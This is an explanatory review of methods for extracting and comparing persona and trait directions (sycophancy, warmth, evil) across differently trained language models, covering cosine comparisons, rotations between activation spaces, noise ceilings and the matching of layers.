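# Measuring similarity of persona representations across differently trained language models

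## What a trait direction is, and why two models' directions cannot be compared directly

A trait direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers associate with a character trait, such as sycophancy, warmth or cruelty. They find it by comparing the model's internal activity on text that shows the trait and on text that does not. They then use it to detect the trait or to strengthen or weaken it. Comparing trait directions across models can show whether systems with different architectures or training histories represent character in similar ways. However, the directions cannot be compared directly, because the numbers in one model's vectors have no fixed relation to the numbers in another's.

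### Tokens, layers and training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Part of each layer, called attention, also brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

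A model's activations at a given layer are the values in its residual stream there, and its activation space is the set of all possible activation vectors at that layer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes this space as organized around directions, where how far a token's vector extends along a direction reflects how salient the corresponding feature is at that point in the processing.

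*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases of training. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict how documents continue. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model answers as a helpful assistant in a dialogue. Post-training methods vary. OLMo-3, an open model whose training checkpoints are public, went through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Other developers use a reward model built from human ratings, or train against a written constitution that describes the intended character. Two "differently trained" models may therefore share a base model and differ only in post-training, or they may differ in both.

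### Personas and the default Assistant

The word "persona" has no settled definition in this literature. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues note in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) that researchers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it through the training data, as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Marks and colleagues define personas as the characters a model learns to simulate because doing so helps it predict text. Beckmann and Butlin require a stable profile of dispositions that one can identify again in another context and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. A chatbot that plays a pirate for one reply may not have a persona by their definition, though it does in a looser sense.

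Most experiments use a narrow definition of a persona. Moskvoretskii and colleagues treat it as a behavioral disposition, defined by a short description and a rubric for scoring responses. This makes measurement possible, but a disposition such as sycophancy is only one part of a character, so two models that match on it could still differ greatly in character.

The default Assistant is the persona a chat model shows when no prompt asks for another. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the AI assistant, meaning the whole deployed system. The distinction matters because only the character has traits in the relevant sense. To locate the default Assistant in activation space, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three open models 240 questions, once with no system prompt and four times with neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged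 the activations over the responses. For comparison, they had the models answer the same questions in 275 other roles, from editor to ghost.

### From text to a direction

The usual recipe for a trait direction is a difference in means. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who build on a procedure that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, prompt a model to show a trait and prompt it again to show the opposite. For a trait $\tau$ at layer $\ell$ they then compute

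$$v_{\tau,\ell} = \bar{h}^{+}_{\tau,\ell} - \bar{h}^{-}_{\tau,\ell},$$

where $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average activation over the responses that show the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average over the opposite set. Whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, roughly cancels in the subtraction. Whatever separates them stays in, wanted or not. If the cruel answers are also shorter than the kind ones, the "cruelty" direction contains some shortness.

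Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

A direction has two main uses. Probing reads from it: one projects an activation onto the direction and takes the result as a measure of how strongly the trait is present. Steering writes to it, by adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use,

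$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_{\tau,\ell}}{\|v_{\tau,\ell}\|},$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and $c$ sets the strength. The weights stay as they were, and this is the contrast that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, draws with character training, which shapes personality through the data fed to the model. Steering also supplies causal evidence. A probe may pick up something that merely accompanies a trait, whereas a direction that makes the model more sycophantic when added has some influence on sycophancy.

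### Why the raw numbers do not line up

The cosine similarity between two models' sycophancy directions is often undefined because the models differ in width. Cosine similarity uses a dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry, so both need the same number of entries. At each layer, the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates, according to *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026). That of Pythia-70m, a small research model, has 512.

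Equal width makes the cosine computable without making it meaningful, because the coordinates themselves are arbitrary. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows why in two lines of algebra. Write the activation as a row vector $h$ and let the next layer multiply it by a weight matrix $W$. Now rotate every activation, replacing $h$ with $hQ$, and replace $W$ with $Q^{\top}W$. The layer receives

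$$(hQ)(Q^{\top}W) = hW,$$

exactly what it received before. If every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream gets the matching adjustment, the model gives the same output for every input, although every activation inside it has changed. Nothing in the training objective prefers one of these versions to another.

Normalization, which rescales the residual stream before a layer processes it, limits the changes of coordinates that a model's weights can compensate for (Murphy and Brostow, 2026, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*). Without normalization, the weights could compensate for any invertible linear change, including stretches that alter angles. With the normalization common in current models, they can compensate for essentially only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. These preserve angles, so the angle between a model's sycophancy and warmth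 directions doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The overall orientation of the directions is still arbitrary.

In practice the coordinates are not perfectly interchangeable. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that training tends to give some of them a special status, which earlier work attributes to the Adam optimizer. But even if two models both have special coordinates, there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean the same thing in both.

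Comparing raw directions can be badly misleading, even when two models behave identically. In a two-dimensional example, model B is model A with its activation space rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise and its weights adjusted to preserve its behavior.

| Trait | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Warmth | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Bluntness | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

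Within model A, sycophancy and warmth have a cosine of 0.8, sycophancy and bluntness −0.6, and warmth and bluntness 0. Model B has the same three cosines. But for each trait, the cosine between A's direction and B's direction is 0. A's bluntness vector is also identical to B's warmth vector, so a raw comparison would show a perfect match between two different traits. Adding A's warmth vector to B's activations would make B less blunt and more sycophantic, but would not shift the activations along B's own warmth direction.

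Real models behave much like this. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) fed translated sentences to small models of equal width, each trained separately on a single language. For each sentence in one model, they checked whether the nearest activation in the other belonged to its translation. It did 0.2% of the time with raw activations and 88.7% of the time after a single fitted rotation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among the sentences in each model, was 0.713 both before and after, since no rotation can change it. The models' activations therefore already had similar structure before the rotation, but comparing raw coordinates did not show it. The study used sentences rather than traits, but trait directions are averages of activations from the same kind of space.

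Changing only the random seed may be enough to give two models different coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models from separate training runs and found that the rotations between them looked like random draws. This finding warrants some caution because the models are tiny and because McCann also reports that feature vectors learned separately on each model match at average cosines above 0.9 with no rotation applied, which is hard to reconcile with random rotations in 512 dimensions.

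### Checkpoints of one model

Raw cosines make more sense between checkpoints, which are saved states of one model during training. A later checkpoint starts from the weights of an earlier one and inherits its coordinates. The same holds for a base model and the assistant trained from it. When Lu and colleagues ran the responses of the post-trained Gemma 2 27B through its base model, they found nearly the same main axes of variation among roles.

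Inherited coordinates can still drift. McCann fitted a rotation between an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia-70m run, and its distance from no rotation was about half that of the rotations between separate runs. In OLMo-3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest trait directions they could extract had a cosine of only about 0.3 (an angle of some 70 degrees) with those from the end of pre-training. This is still far above chance, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have cosines within a few hundredths of 0. The coordinates may have drifted, or the model may have changed how it represents the trait. The different source text may also have contributed, since each checkpoint wrote its own example responses.

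The text used to extract a direction affects the result even when the weights are identical. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted an Assistant Axis from a single model, Qwen3-32B, in 31 languages. The axis runs from the average of role-played characters to the default Assistant. Cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. The paper also repeated the extraction within a language, which makes it possible to tell a different direction from a badly measured one. Two English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886, so noise explains some of the Swahili gap, but far from all of it.

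### Ways round the obstacle, and what "the same" can mean

One of three ways to compare models that share no coordinates is to compare the relations between traits instead of the vectors themselves. Researchers compute a table of cosines between all the traits in each model, then check whether the two tables agree, as in representational similarity analysis. The models can have different widths, because twenty traits give a 20-by-20 table in any model. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) states the assumption behind an early version of this idea, that angles stay the same from one network to another.

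Researchers can also fit a map between two models on shared material and use it to carry a direction from one to the other. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, for pairs of language models from different families. By their measure of steering, the rotation recovered 92% of what the best unrestricted linear map achieved. Their directions represent single words, which are simpler than traits. The remaining option is to learn one dictionary of features for both models and see which features they share.

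These methods do not all answer the same question, because a claim that two models have "the same persona representation" may mean any of three things:

- **Same geometry:** the traits stand in the same relations to one another in both models, or a simple map lines them up.
- **Same causal effect:** a direction from one model, once mapped, changes the other's output in the way that the other's own direction does.
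- **Same behavior:** the two models respond alike when nobody touches their activations.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) divides existing measures into representational ones, which compare activations, and functional ones, which compare outputs, and describes each as giving a partial view. Answering the causal question requires both, since it involves changing the activations and then examining the output.

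Tests of geometry, causal effect and behavior can give different results. OLMo-3's earliest directions still steered the finished assistant, even though their cosine of 0.3 was a weak geometric match. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite kind of case when they replaced a model's activation for a country's name with the English model's activation for another country. With the fitted rotation, the probability of the second country's capital rose in 66 to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Without the rotation, it rose in fewer than the 50% of cases expected by chance, although the underlying geometry was the same in both tests. In OLMo-3, how often a checkpoint expressed a trait when prompted did not track how strongly its direction steered, and directions from checkpoints that seldom expressed the trait could steer as well as later ones.

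## Extracting the same trait from each model

To compare how two models represent a trait, researchers must extract a direction for that trait from each model. Usually, each model writes the text used to extract its direction. The directions can then differ because the models represent the trait differently or because they wrote different text. Giving both models the same text rules out the second explanation, but the directions reflect how each model represents a trait it reads about, which may differ from how it represents a trait it displays.

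### The Persona Vectors pipeline

Much recent work follows a pipeline that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the Big Five personality traits and describes its steps. The pipeline starts with a short description of the trait, which a language model turns into five pairs of system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), forty questions and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. Half of the questions are for extraction and half are for testing the result.

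Researchers can write the materials once and use them for both models. Writing new materials for each model would change the definition of the trait along with the model. Feng and colleagues tested how much the source of the prompts matters by steering Llama-3-8B with vectors from four sets of prompts. Prompts written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to an average score of 9.60 on a personality benchmark, and prompts written by a one-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 8.93, so even a small model can write usable prompts. But the test measured steering, and two vectors can steer about equally well while pointing in different directions.

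Next, the model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five versions of the instruction, which gives 100 answers for each persona. The same wording may not work as the same instruction for two models, because chat models differ in how they format a system prompt and how closely they follow it, and base models aren't trained to follow one. For the base checkpoints of OLMo-3, the researchers therefore described a character called Alex and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". A comparison between a base model and a chat model may therefore use quite different prompts.

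The answers also differ in length, style and which aspect of the trait they show. OLMo-3's sycophantic answers became less indirect over pre-training, with fewer of them avoiding the problem with a user's view. Apertus-8B, another open model, did not show this decline. The behavior behind a "sycophancy" vector can therefore change during training, and the change can differ between models.

The contrast between the two prompts also depends on the model's default behavior. The model that Feng and colleagues steered scored 93.5 out of 100 for dependability beforehand. Asking such a model to be dependable can change little, so most of the contrast has to come from the prompt that asks for the opposite. In a less dependable model, both prompts would contribute.

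A language model judge then scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and researchers discard answers that score too low on either. The choice of judge seems to matter little. When Feng and colleagues had three human experts rate 200 answers, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.91 on average. In OLMo-3, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave vectors with cosine similarities of at least 0.93 to the originals. The number of answers that pass is a bigger concern. If 90 answers from one model pass and only 15 from the other, the second model's direction is noisier and reflects only the few answers in which that model showed the trait.

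Researchers average the residual stream over the response tokens in each remaining answer, then average over answers. Different tokenizers split the same sentence differently, which changes the weight of each word in the average. If a model reasons before it answers, researchers also have to decide whether the reasoning counts as part of the response.

Finally, they subtract one set's average from the other's. The resulting direction therefore depends on how the model behaves when the trait is suppressed, as well as when it is expressed. Suppose two models write equally sycophantic answers, but one responds to the suppressing prompt with blunt criticism and the other with polite disagreement. The first model's sycophancy vector will then contain some politeness, and the second's will contain much less.

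### Giving every model the same text

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) avoids these differences by having every model read the same stories. Its dataset, Feature Stories, covers 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (exploiting a reward system without achieving its purpose). Humans write only a one- or two-sentence description of each pair. A language model then invents a situation and writes two stories about it, one for each side of the pair, with the same setting and characters.

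Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the stories in five languages and ten genres. They produced 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, about two million in total, for roughly $500. The researchers fed the stories to the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They skipped the first 50 tokens of each story and took the difference in means over the rest.

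The comparison deliberately uses an explicit opposite. Some earlier work instead compared each emotion with the average of all the others. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that a "calm" vector made this way mostly captures the difference between positive and negative feelings, because most of the other emotions are negative. The vector also changes whenever someone adds an emotion to the list.

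Because all the models are given the same text, differences between their directions can't come from differences in what they wrote. Adding the directions to the three chat models also shifted their responses toward the intended traits, so the directions have some connection to behavior. But using shared text leaves out each model's own way of being sycophantic or warm, which may be what a comparison of personas is meant to measure. The text may also suit some models better than others. Half of the stories come from a Qwen model, so they may be closer to what Qwen3-8B would write than to what Llama would.

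Researchers could combine the two designs by having each model read both its own answers and the other model's. This gives two directions per model, and the cosine between them measures how much the text alone affects the direction. This comparison needs no alignment between models, because both directions lie in the same activation space.

### Sample size and the noise ceiling

Every trait direction is an estimate from a limited sample of text. To test how many stories a stable estimate needs, Scherbakov and colleagues extracted the same direction twice from each model, using separate samples of stories. With 8 stories per side, the two vectors had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories per side, the median was 0.91 to 0.93.

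Given one new story from each side, the 8-story vectors already ranked the two correctly 81 to 93% of the time. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that a direction is accurate.

A short calculation shows how this noise affects comparisons. Write an estimated direction as $a = u + e$, where $u$ is the direction that unlimited data would give and $e$ is the sampling error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors from two separate samples are almost at right angles to each other and to $u$. Two estimates of the same direction therefore have only $u$ in common, and their cosine is about

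$$r = \frac{\|u\|^2}{\|u\|^2 + \|e\|^2}.$$

This is the split-half cosine. Now let $b = w + f$ be the estimate from a second model, in the same coordinates. The errors again drop out of the dot product, but they still add to the lengths of the vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) \approx \frac{u \cdot w}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2+\|e\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|w\|^2+\|f\|^2}} = \cos(u,w)\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}.$$

The observed cosine is the true cosine multiplied by $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. This factor is the noise ceiling, the highest cosine to expect even if the true directions are identical. Dividing the observed cosine by this ceiling gives an estimate of the true cosine.

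Suppose two models represent warmth identically, and researchers extract it from 8 stories per side in each model. If the split-half cosines are 0.47 and 0.39, the expected cosine between the models is $\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.39} \approx 0.43$, an angle of about 65 degrees. This angle comes entirely from noise in the extraction, but could easily be mistaken for a large difference in how the models represent warmth. If both split-half cosines were 0.92, the expected cosine between the same two models would also be 0.92.

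The correction can also show that a difference is real. For Qwen3-32B's Swahili and English Assistant Axes, the agreement between repeated runs gives a ceiling of 0.93. Correcting for this raises their cosine only from 0.378 to 0.41, so noise explains very little of the difference between the axes.

The squared length of the error shrinks in proportion to the number of examples $N$, which gives $r = N/(N+k)$. Here $k$ is the number of examples at which signal and noise are equally strong. The formula fits the results from Feature Stories well:

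| Stories per side | How the two sides were sampled | Observed cosine | Cosine from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | independently | 0.39–0.47 | used to find $k$ (9.0–12.5) |
| 128 | independently | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | in matched pairs | 0.988–0.990 | used to find $k$ (2.5–3.0) |
| 500 | in matched pairs | 0.994–0.995 | 0.994–0.995 |

By this estimate, keeping each story paired with its counterpart helps about as much as having four times as many stories, because differences in plot and setting cancel within each pair instead of adding noise.

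A split-half cosine $r$ describes vectors made from half of the data. If a study compares vectors made from all of it, the relevant value is $2r/(1+r)$, by the same formula. Each trait also needs its own ceiling, because directions converge more slowly when the two sides of a pair use similar words. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% of pairs in all three models.

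The noise ceiling reflects only sources of variation that differ between the two halves. If 100 answers respond to the same 20 questions, a random split puts almost every question in both halves, and any quirk of the questions looks like part of the trait. Keeping all the answers to a question in the same half makes the test stricter.

A related problem arises when both models' directions are extracted from the same stories. If the warm stories happen to mention food more often than the cold ones, both warmth directions will partly represent food, and this shared error will make the models look more alike than they are. Extracting each model's direction from a different half of the stories would avoid this.

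### How much the prompt and the text matter

Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether the words around a story affect the direction. They presented the same stories in five formats, including the bare text, a user's message and an assistant's reply to a request for a story. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine between directions from different formats ranged from 0.918 to 0.972. Some of these comparisons are also between the base model and the chat model, so the format alone may have an even smaller effect.

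Verbosity, calibration and ways of reasoning were among the traits most sensitive to format, while comforting versus tormenting barely changed. The researchers' explanation is that a new format changes the register of the text, and directions for style change with it. A study of personas therefore needs to match formats more carefully for a trait such as verbosity than for one such as cruelty.

Changing which model wrote the stories had a larger effect. Vectors from the Qwen stories and the DeepSeek stories had a median cosine of about 0.87, although the vectors from each set could classify the other set's stories almost perfectly. Noise explains little of the difference between the vectors, because each model wrote 500 stories per side.

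The kind of text can matter even more. For the trait "evil", Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the OLMo-3 base model: describing Alex's character, continuing a dialogue and continuing a story. The three vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, yet steering with each one raised the trait score by an average of 10 to 13 points on the 100-point scale. They also brought out different kinds of evil. The dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism.

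Sampling noise could explain part of the disagreement, since only 14% of the dialogue answers and 28% of the stories passed the filter, compared with 72% of the descriptions. The comparison also covers only one trait, though the cosines were also low in Apertus-8B. Still, it suggests that a study using descriptions for one model and dialogue for another could find a large difference between the models where none exists.

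*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found the lowest agreement, between a reading method and a generating method. The reading method takes the vector from the last token of each short passage that conveys an emotion. The generating method has the model write stories about the emotion and takes the vector from a token halfway through each one. The two methods' tables of cosines between emotions correlated at 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B.

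These figures do not isolate the effect of reading versus generating, because the two methods also used different layers and different baselines. One subtracts the average of all the emotions and the other subtracts neutral stories. Jeong also does not report a noise ceiling, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement is noise. A check that two software libraries give the same vectors cannot show this either, because it used the same passages both times.

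The generating side may well have been quite noisy. Each emotion had 50 stories, ten from each of five prompts, and the model always chose the most probable next token. Repeated runs of a prompt should therefore give nearly the same story, which leaves about five distinct stories per emotion. In Feature Stories, even vectors from eight stories per side did not reproduce well.

Jeong also changed eight details of the generating method at once, including the number of prompts, the layer and the token position. The correlation between the old and new tables was 0.019 in Mistral and 0.033 in Llama. Jeong takes this as a sign that "generation-based extraction" is too vague a description for results to be comparable across papers. The warning is fair, but the experiment can't show which details matter. One version used a single output from a single prompt, so noise alone might produce a correlation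 near zero. The paper is also inconsistent about whether that version ran at 8-bit or 16-bit precision.

Running the models at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision, with the other settings unchanged, gave correlations of 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama. But the models wrote new stories at each precision. A small rounding difference can change one word and then everything that follows it, so part of the effect may come from different text. Feeding the same text to both versions would show whether it does. Until someone tests this, running both models at the same precision is safest.

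In Mistral, the reading method agreed better with 8-bit generation (0.409) than with 16-bit generation (0.091), although the reading itself ran at 16 bits. It is hard to see why lower precision would make the two methods agree more, so the difference is plausibly noise.

Jeong's low correlations are compatible with the high cosines in the format test because the two experiments changed different things. The format test used the same stories, layer and averaging throughout, and the added words were identical for both sides of each pair, so much of their effect cancelled in the subtraction. Jeong changed the text itself and most of the procedure, and used far fewer distinct examples.

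The two scores also measure different things. The format test compares each vector with another version of itself, whereas Jeong compares how the emotions relate to one another. If many pairs of emotions have similar cosines, small shifts in the vectors can reorder the pairs and lower the correlation. Jeong's main comparison between model families avoids most of these problems by using the reading method at 16-bit precision throughout.

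### When a model declines to write the examples

Sometimes the pipeline produces no direction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model with safety training. For the trait "evil", Qwen3-8B wrote enough positive examples, but gpt-oss-20b declined to write them. Without positive examples to average, the standard method could not do the subtraction that produces the vector.

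The failed extraction is missing data and does not show that gpt-oss-20b lacks a representation of the trait. If anything, declining such requests suggests that the model can recognize what they ask for. Zeng and colleagues also found that adding a direction from a related model to gpt-oss-20b raised its trait score, although they did not compare it with random vectors of the same length and do not claim to have found the model's own direction for the trait.

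Extraction can also fail because a model lacks the ability to express the trait. The earliest OLMo-3 checkpoints could not write coherent text that showed the traits, so they yielded no vectors either. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore treat the first successful extraction as the latest point at which the representation could have formed.

If extraction fails for a trait in one model, the comparison should report that trait as missing, not as a similarity of zero. Dropping the trait from both models can bias the comparison, because refusals are most likely for the traits that safety training targets. The models may differ most on those traits, so leaving them out could make the models look more alike than they are.

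Partial refusals are harder to notice. If a model writes only mild examples of cruelty, extraction still produces a vector, but the vector represents mild cruelty. Reporting how many answers passed the filter and how strongly they showed the trait would reveal the problem. Using existing text avoids both kinds of refusal, since a model that won't write a cruel story can still process one.

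## Matching layers and activation scales

Extraction can produce a direction at every layer, so comparing two models requires choosing which layers to pair. Layer 20 of a 32-layer model could be paired with layer 20 of a 48-layer model by counting from the input, layer 36 by counting back from the output, or layer 30 by matching fractional depth (a layer's position divided by the number of layers). Training does not ensure that any of these layers performs the same function as the original layer.

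Comparing the wrong layers can hide similarities between models, and can even make a model look different from itself. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) ran 2,048 web texts through Llama-3.1-8B and looked for the ten texts whose activations were closest to those of a text about ice climbing. Llama's layers 10 and 30 gave lists with no texts in common, but seven of the ten texts from its layer 10 also appeared in the list from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from another company.

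### Equal fractional depth

Matching layers at equal fractional depth is the simplest rule, and researchers can choose it before they see any results. Wolfram and Schein's wider data give it some support. They compared the layers of 24 models, scoring each pair of layers by the share of nearest neighbors they had in common. For every pair of models, layers at roughly proportional depths shared more neighbors than other layers did.

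Sadeghi and Becker (2026) applied the rule to three models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, using layer 14 of 32 in two of them and layer 21 of 48 in the third. Their probes for truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question worked almost as well at these layers as at the best of ten depths.

Matching layers by fractional depth is only approximate. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B is 31% of the way through the model, while layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B is at 48%. The mismatch can be larger when models differ greatly in depth. Wolfram and Schein found that the early layers of Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, corresponded almost one to one with those of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80. Equal fractional depth would instead pair Mistral's layer 10 with Llama's layer 25. The pattern also depends on the text, since layers at equal depths were no longer the best matches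 for random strings of characters.

Persona vectors provide a clearer counterexample. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for six traits at every layer of two models, then computed the cosine similarity between each trait's vectors for all pairs of layers within a model. These comparisons are meaningful because every layer of a model adds to the same residual stream.

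In Qwen2.5-7B, the trait's direction changes gradually at first, turns sharply at layer 20 of 28 (about 71% of depth) and then stays nearly constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, the turn comes at layer 14 of 32 (about 44%). Between these two depths, matching layers by fractional depth pairs a Qwen vector from before the turn with a Llama vector from after it. At half depth, for example, Qwen's layer 14 is paired with Llama's layer 16. The two vectors could then look different even if both models end up representing the trait in the same way.

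Izawa and colleagues also checked whether the turn reflects a general change in processing. Average activations on ordinary answers turned at other layers, and Llama's showed no marked change at layer 14. Matching layers on ordinary text, as Wolfram and Schein do, may therefore not work for persona vectors.

Researchers could line up the turns instead, but not every model has a single clear turn. Gemma-3-12B showed several, at layers that varied by trait, and Qwen3-30B showed no clear one.

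### Choosing the best layer in each model

Another approach is to choose the layer in each model where the directions work best. One version uses the layer where steering works best, which ties the comparison to behavior. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with ten personality vectors at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Layer 20 gave the highest average trait score and was best for eight of the ten vectors. Chen and colleagues searched every fourth layer and also chose layer 20 for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B, but layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B.

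The best steering layer depends on how researchers steer and what they measure. Feng and colleagues used the same raw coefficient at every layer, although the same coefficient can have a weak effect at one layer and a strong effect at another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, adjusted for this and tested concepts such as Paris in five Qwen3 models, finding that the best layer was at about 80% of depth in all five. But they measured the probability of particular words, which late layers may affect more directly than they affect the character of a whole answer.

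A version that needs less compute skips steering and uses the layer that best separates the traits. Jeong subtracted the average of 21 emotion vectors from each one and chose the layer where the resulting vectors had the lowest average pairwise cosine similarity. Across twelve models, this layer ranged from 25% to 58% of model depth. Some families had similar values, such as Llama, with 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and 38% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the layer was at about 54%.

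This criterion has a mathematical flaw. After the subtraction, the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ add up to zero, so

$$0=\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i\|v_i\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}v_i\cdot v_j .$$

If all the vectors have the same length, their average cosine must be $-1/(n-1)$, the lowest possible value, however they are arranged. For 21 emotions, this is −0.05. The rule therefore mostly responds to differences in the vectors' lengths, not to how distinct the emotions are. A layer that distinguishes only pleasant from unpleasant emotions, with 10 vectors pointing one way and 11 the opposite way, would still have an average cosine of −0.048, almost a perfect score. Measuring how well the directions classify new text would be a better test of separation.

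The rule can also choose different layers before and after post-training. In Gemma-3 1B, which has 26 layers, it chose layer 9 before and layer 15 after. This shift may partly reflect a numerical failure, because at 16-bit precision the base model's activations gave invalid numbers from about layer 12 onward, so the rule could not have chosen layer 15 for that model.

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, used a criterion closer to character. They gave each model about 2,000 persona descriptions and looked for the layer where personas with similar activations also behaved similarly. They chose the layer using 200 personas set aside for this purpose, but considered only layers 12 to 20. The different criteria disagree even for the same model:

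| Criterion | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp turn in persona vectors (Izawa and colleagues) | 20 | 14 |
| Best steering in a coarse search (Chen and colleagues) | 20 for most traits | 16 |
| Closest match to behavior (Xu and colleagues) | 16 | 16 |
| Lowest average cosine between emotions (Jeong) | not tested | 12 |

Small differences between layer numbers in the table may not mean much, because software libraries number layers differently. Jeong notes that the output of layer 11 in one common library appears as entry 12 in another, which stores the input embedding as entry 0. The gap between layers 16 and 20 in Qwen matters more, because the persona vectors change direction between them.

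### Searching every pair of layers

Researchers can avoid choosing a layer in advance by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other. The grid of scores shows whether the representations are similar across a continuous band of layers or only at an isolated pair. But reporting only the highest score can make unrelated models look similar.

Suppose two models have no real correspondence, and a researcher compares each of 10 layers in one with each of 10 layers in the other. This gives 100 scores. Assume the scores are independent and normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

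| | One pair chosen in advance | Best of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score by chance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Score that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 0.16 | 0.33 |

About 13% of unrelated model pairs would reach a best score of 0.30 somewhere in the grid, even though that score would look convincing against the threshold for a single layer pair. Comparing every layer of a 32-layer model with every layer of a 48-layer model gives 1,536 pairs, and the average best score by chance rises to about 0.34.

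When similarity is reported as the highest score across all pairs of layers, deeper models can look more alike simply because they have more pairs to search. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) demonstrated this inflation with random data in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The highest similarity between two unrelated synthetic models was greater when each had 128 layers than when each had 2. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the average inflation grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs.

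The thresholds in the example are too strict for real models, because neighboring layers tend to give similar scores. If the 100 scores were equivalent to only 10 independent ones, the 5% threshold for the best score would fall from 0.33 to about 0.26. Researchers rarely know the equivalent number of independent scores, but they can estimate the threshold by shuffling the data.

For trait directions, the researcher shuffles the trait labels in one model, so that its sycophancy vector might be compared with the other model's warmth vector. Using the same shuffle at all 10 layers preserves the similarity between neighboring layers. The researcher then recalculates the 100 layer-pair scores and records the highest. Repeating this many times gives a null baseline for the best score. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest corrected score doesn't work, as Gröger and colleagues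 confirmed in simulations.

The test needs enough traits to produce a small p-value. Four traits can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match could not give a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04.

The other remedy is to choose the layers on one set of traits and measure similarity on another. With 20 traits, a researcher could find the best pair of layers using 10 and then report that pair's score on the other 10. For unrelated models, the expected score is again 0. Closely related traits, such as cruelty and malice, should stay in the same set, or the second set will not be an independent test.

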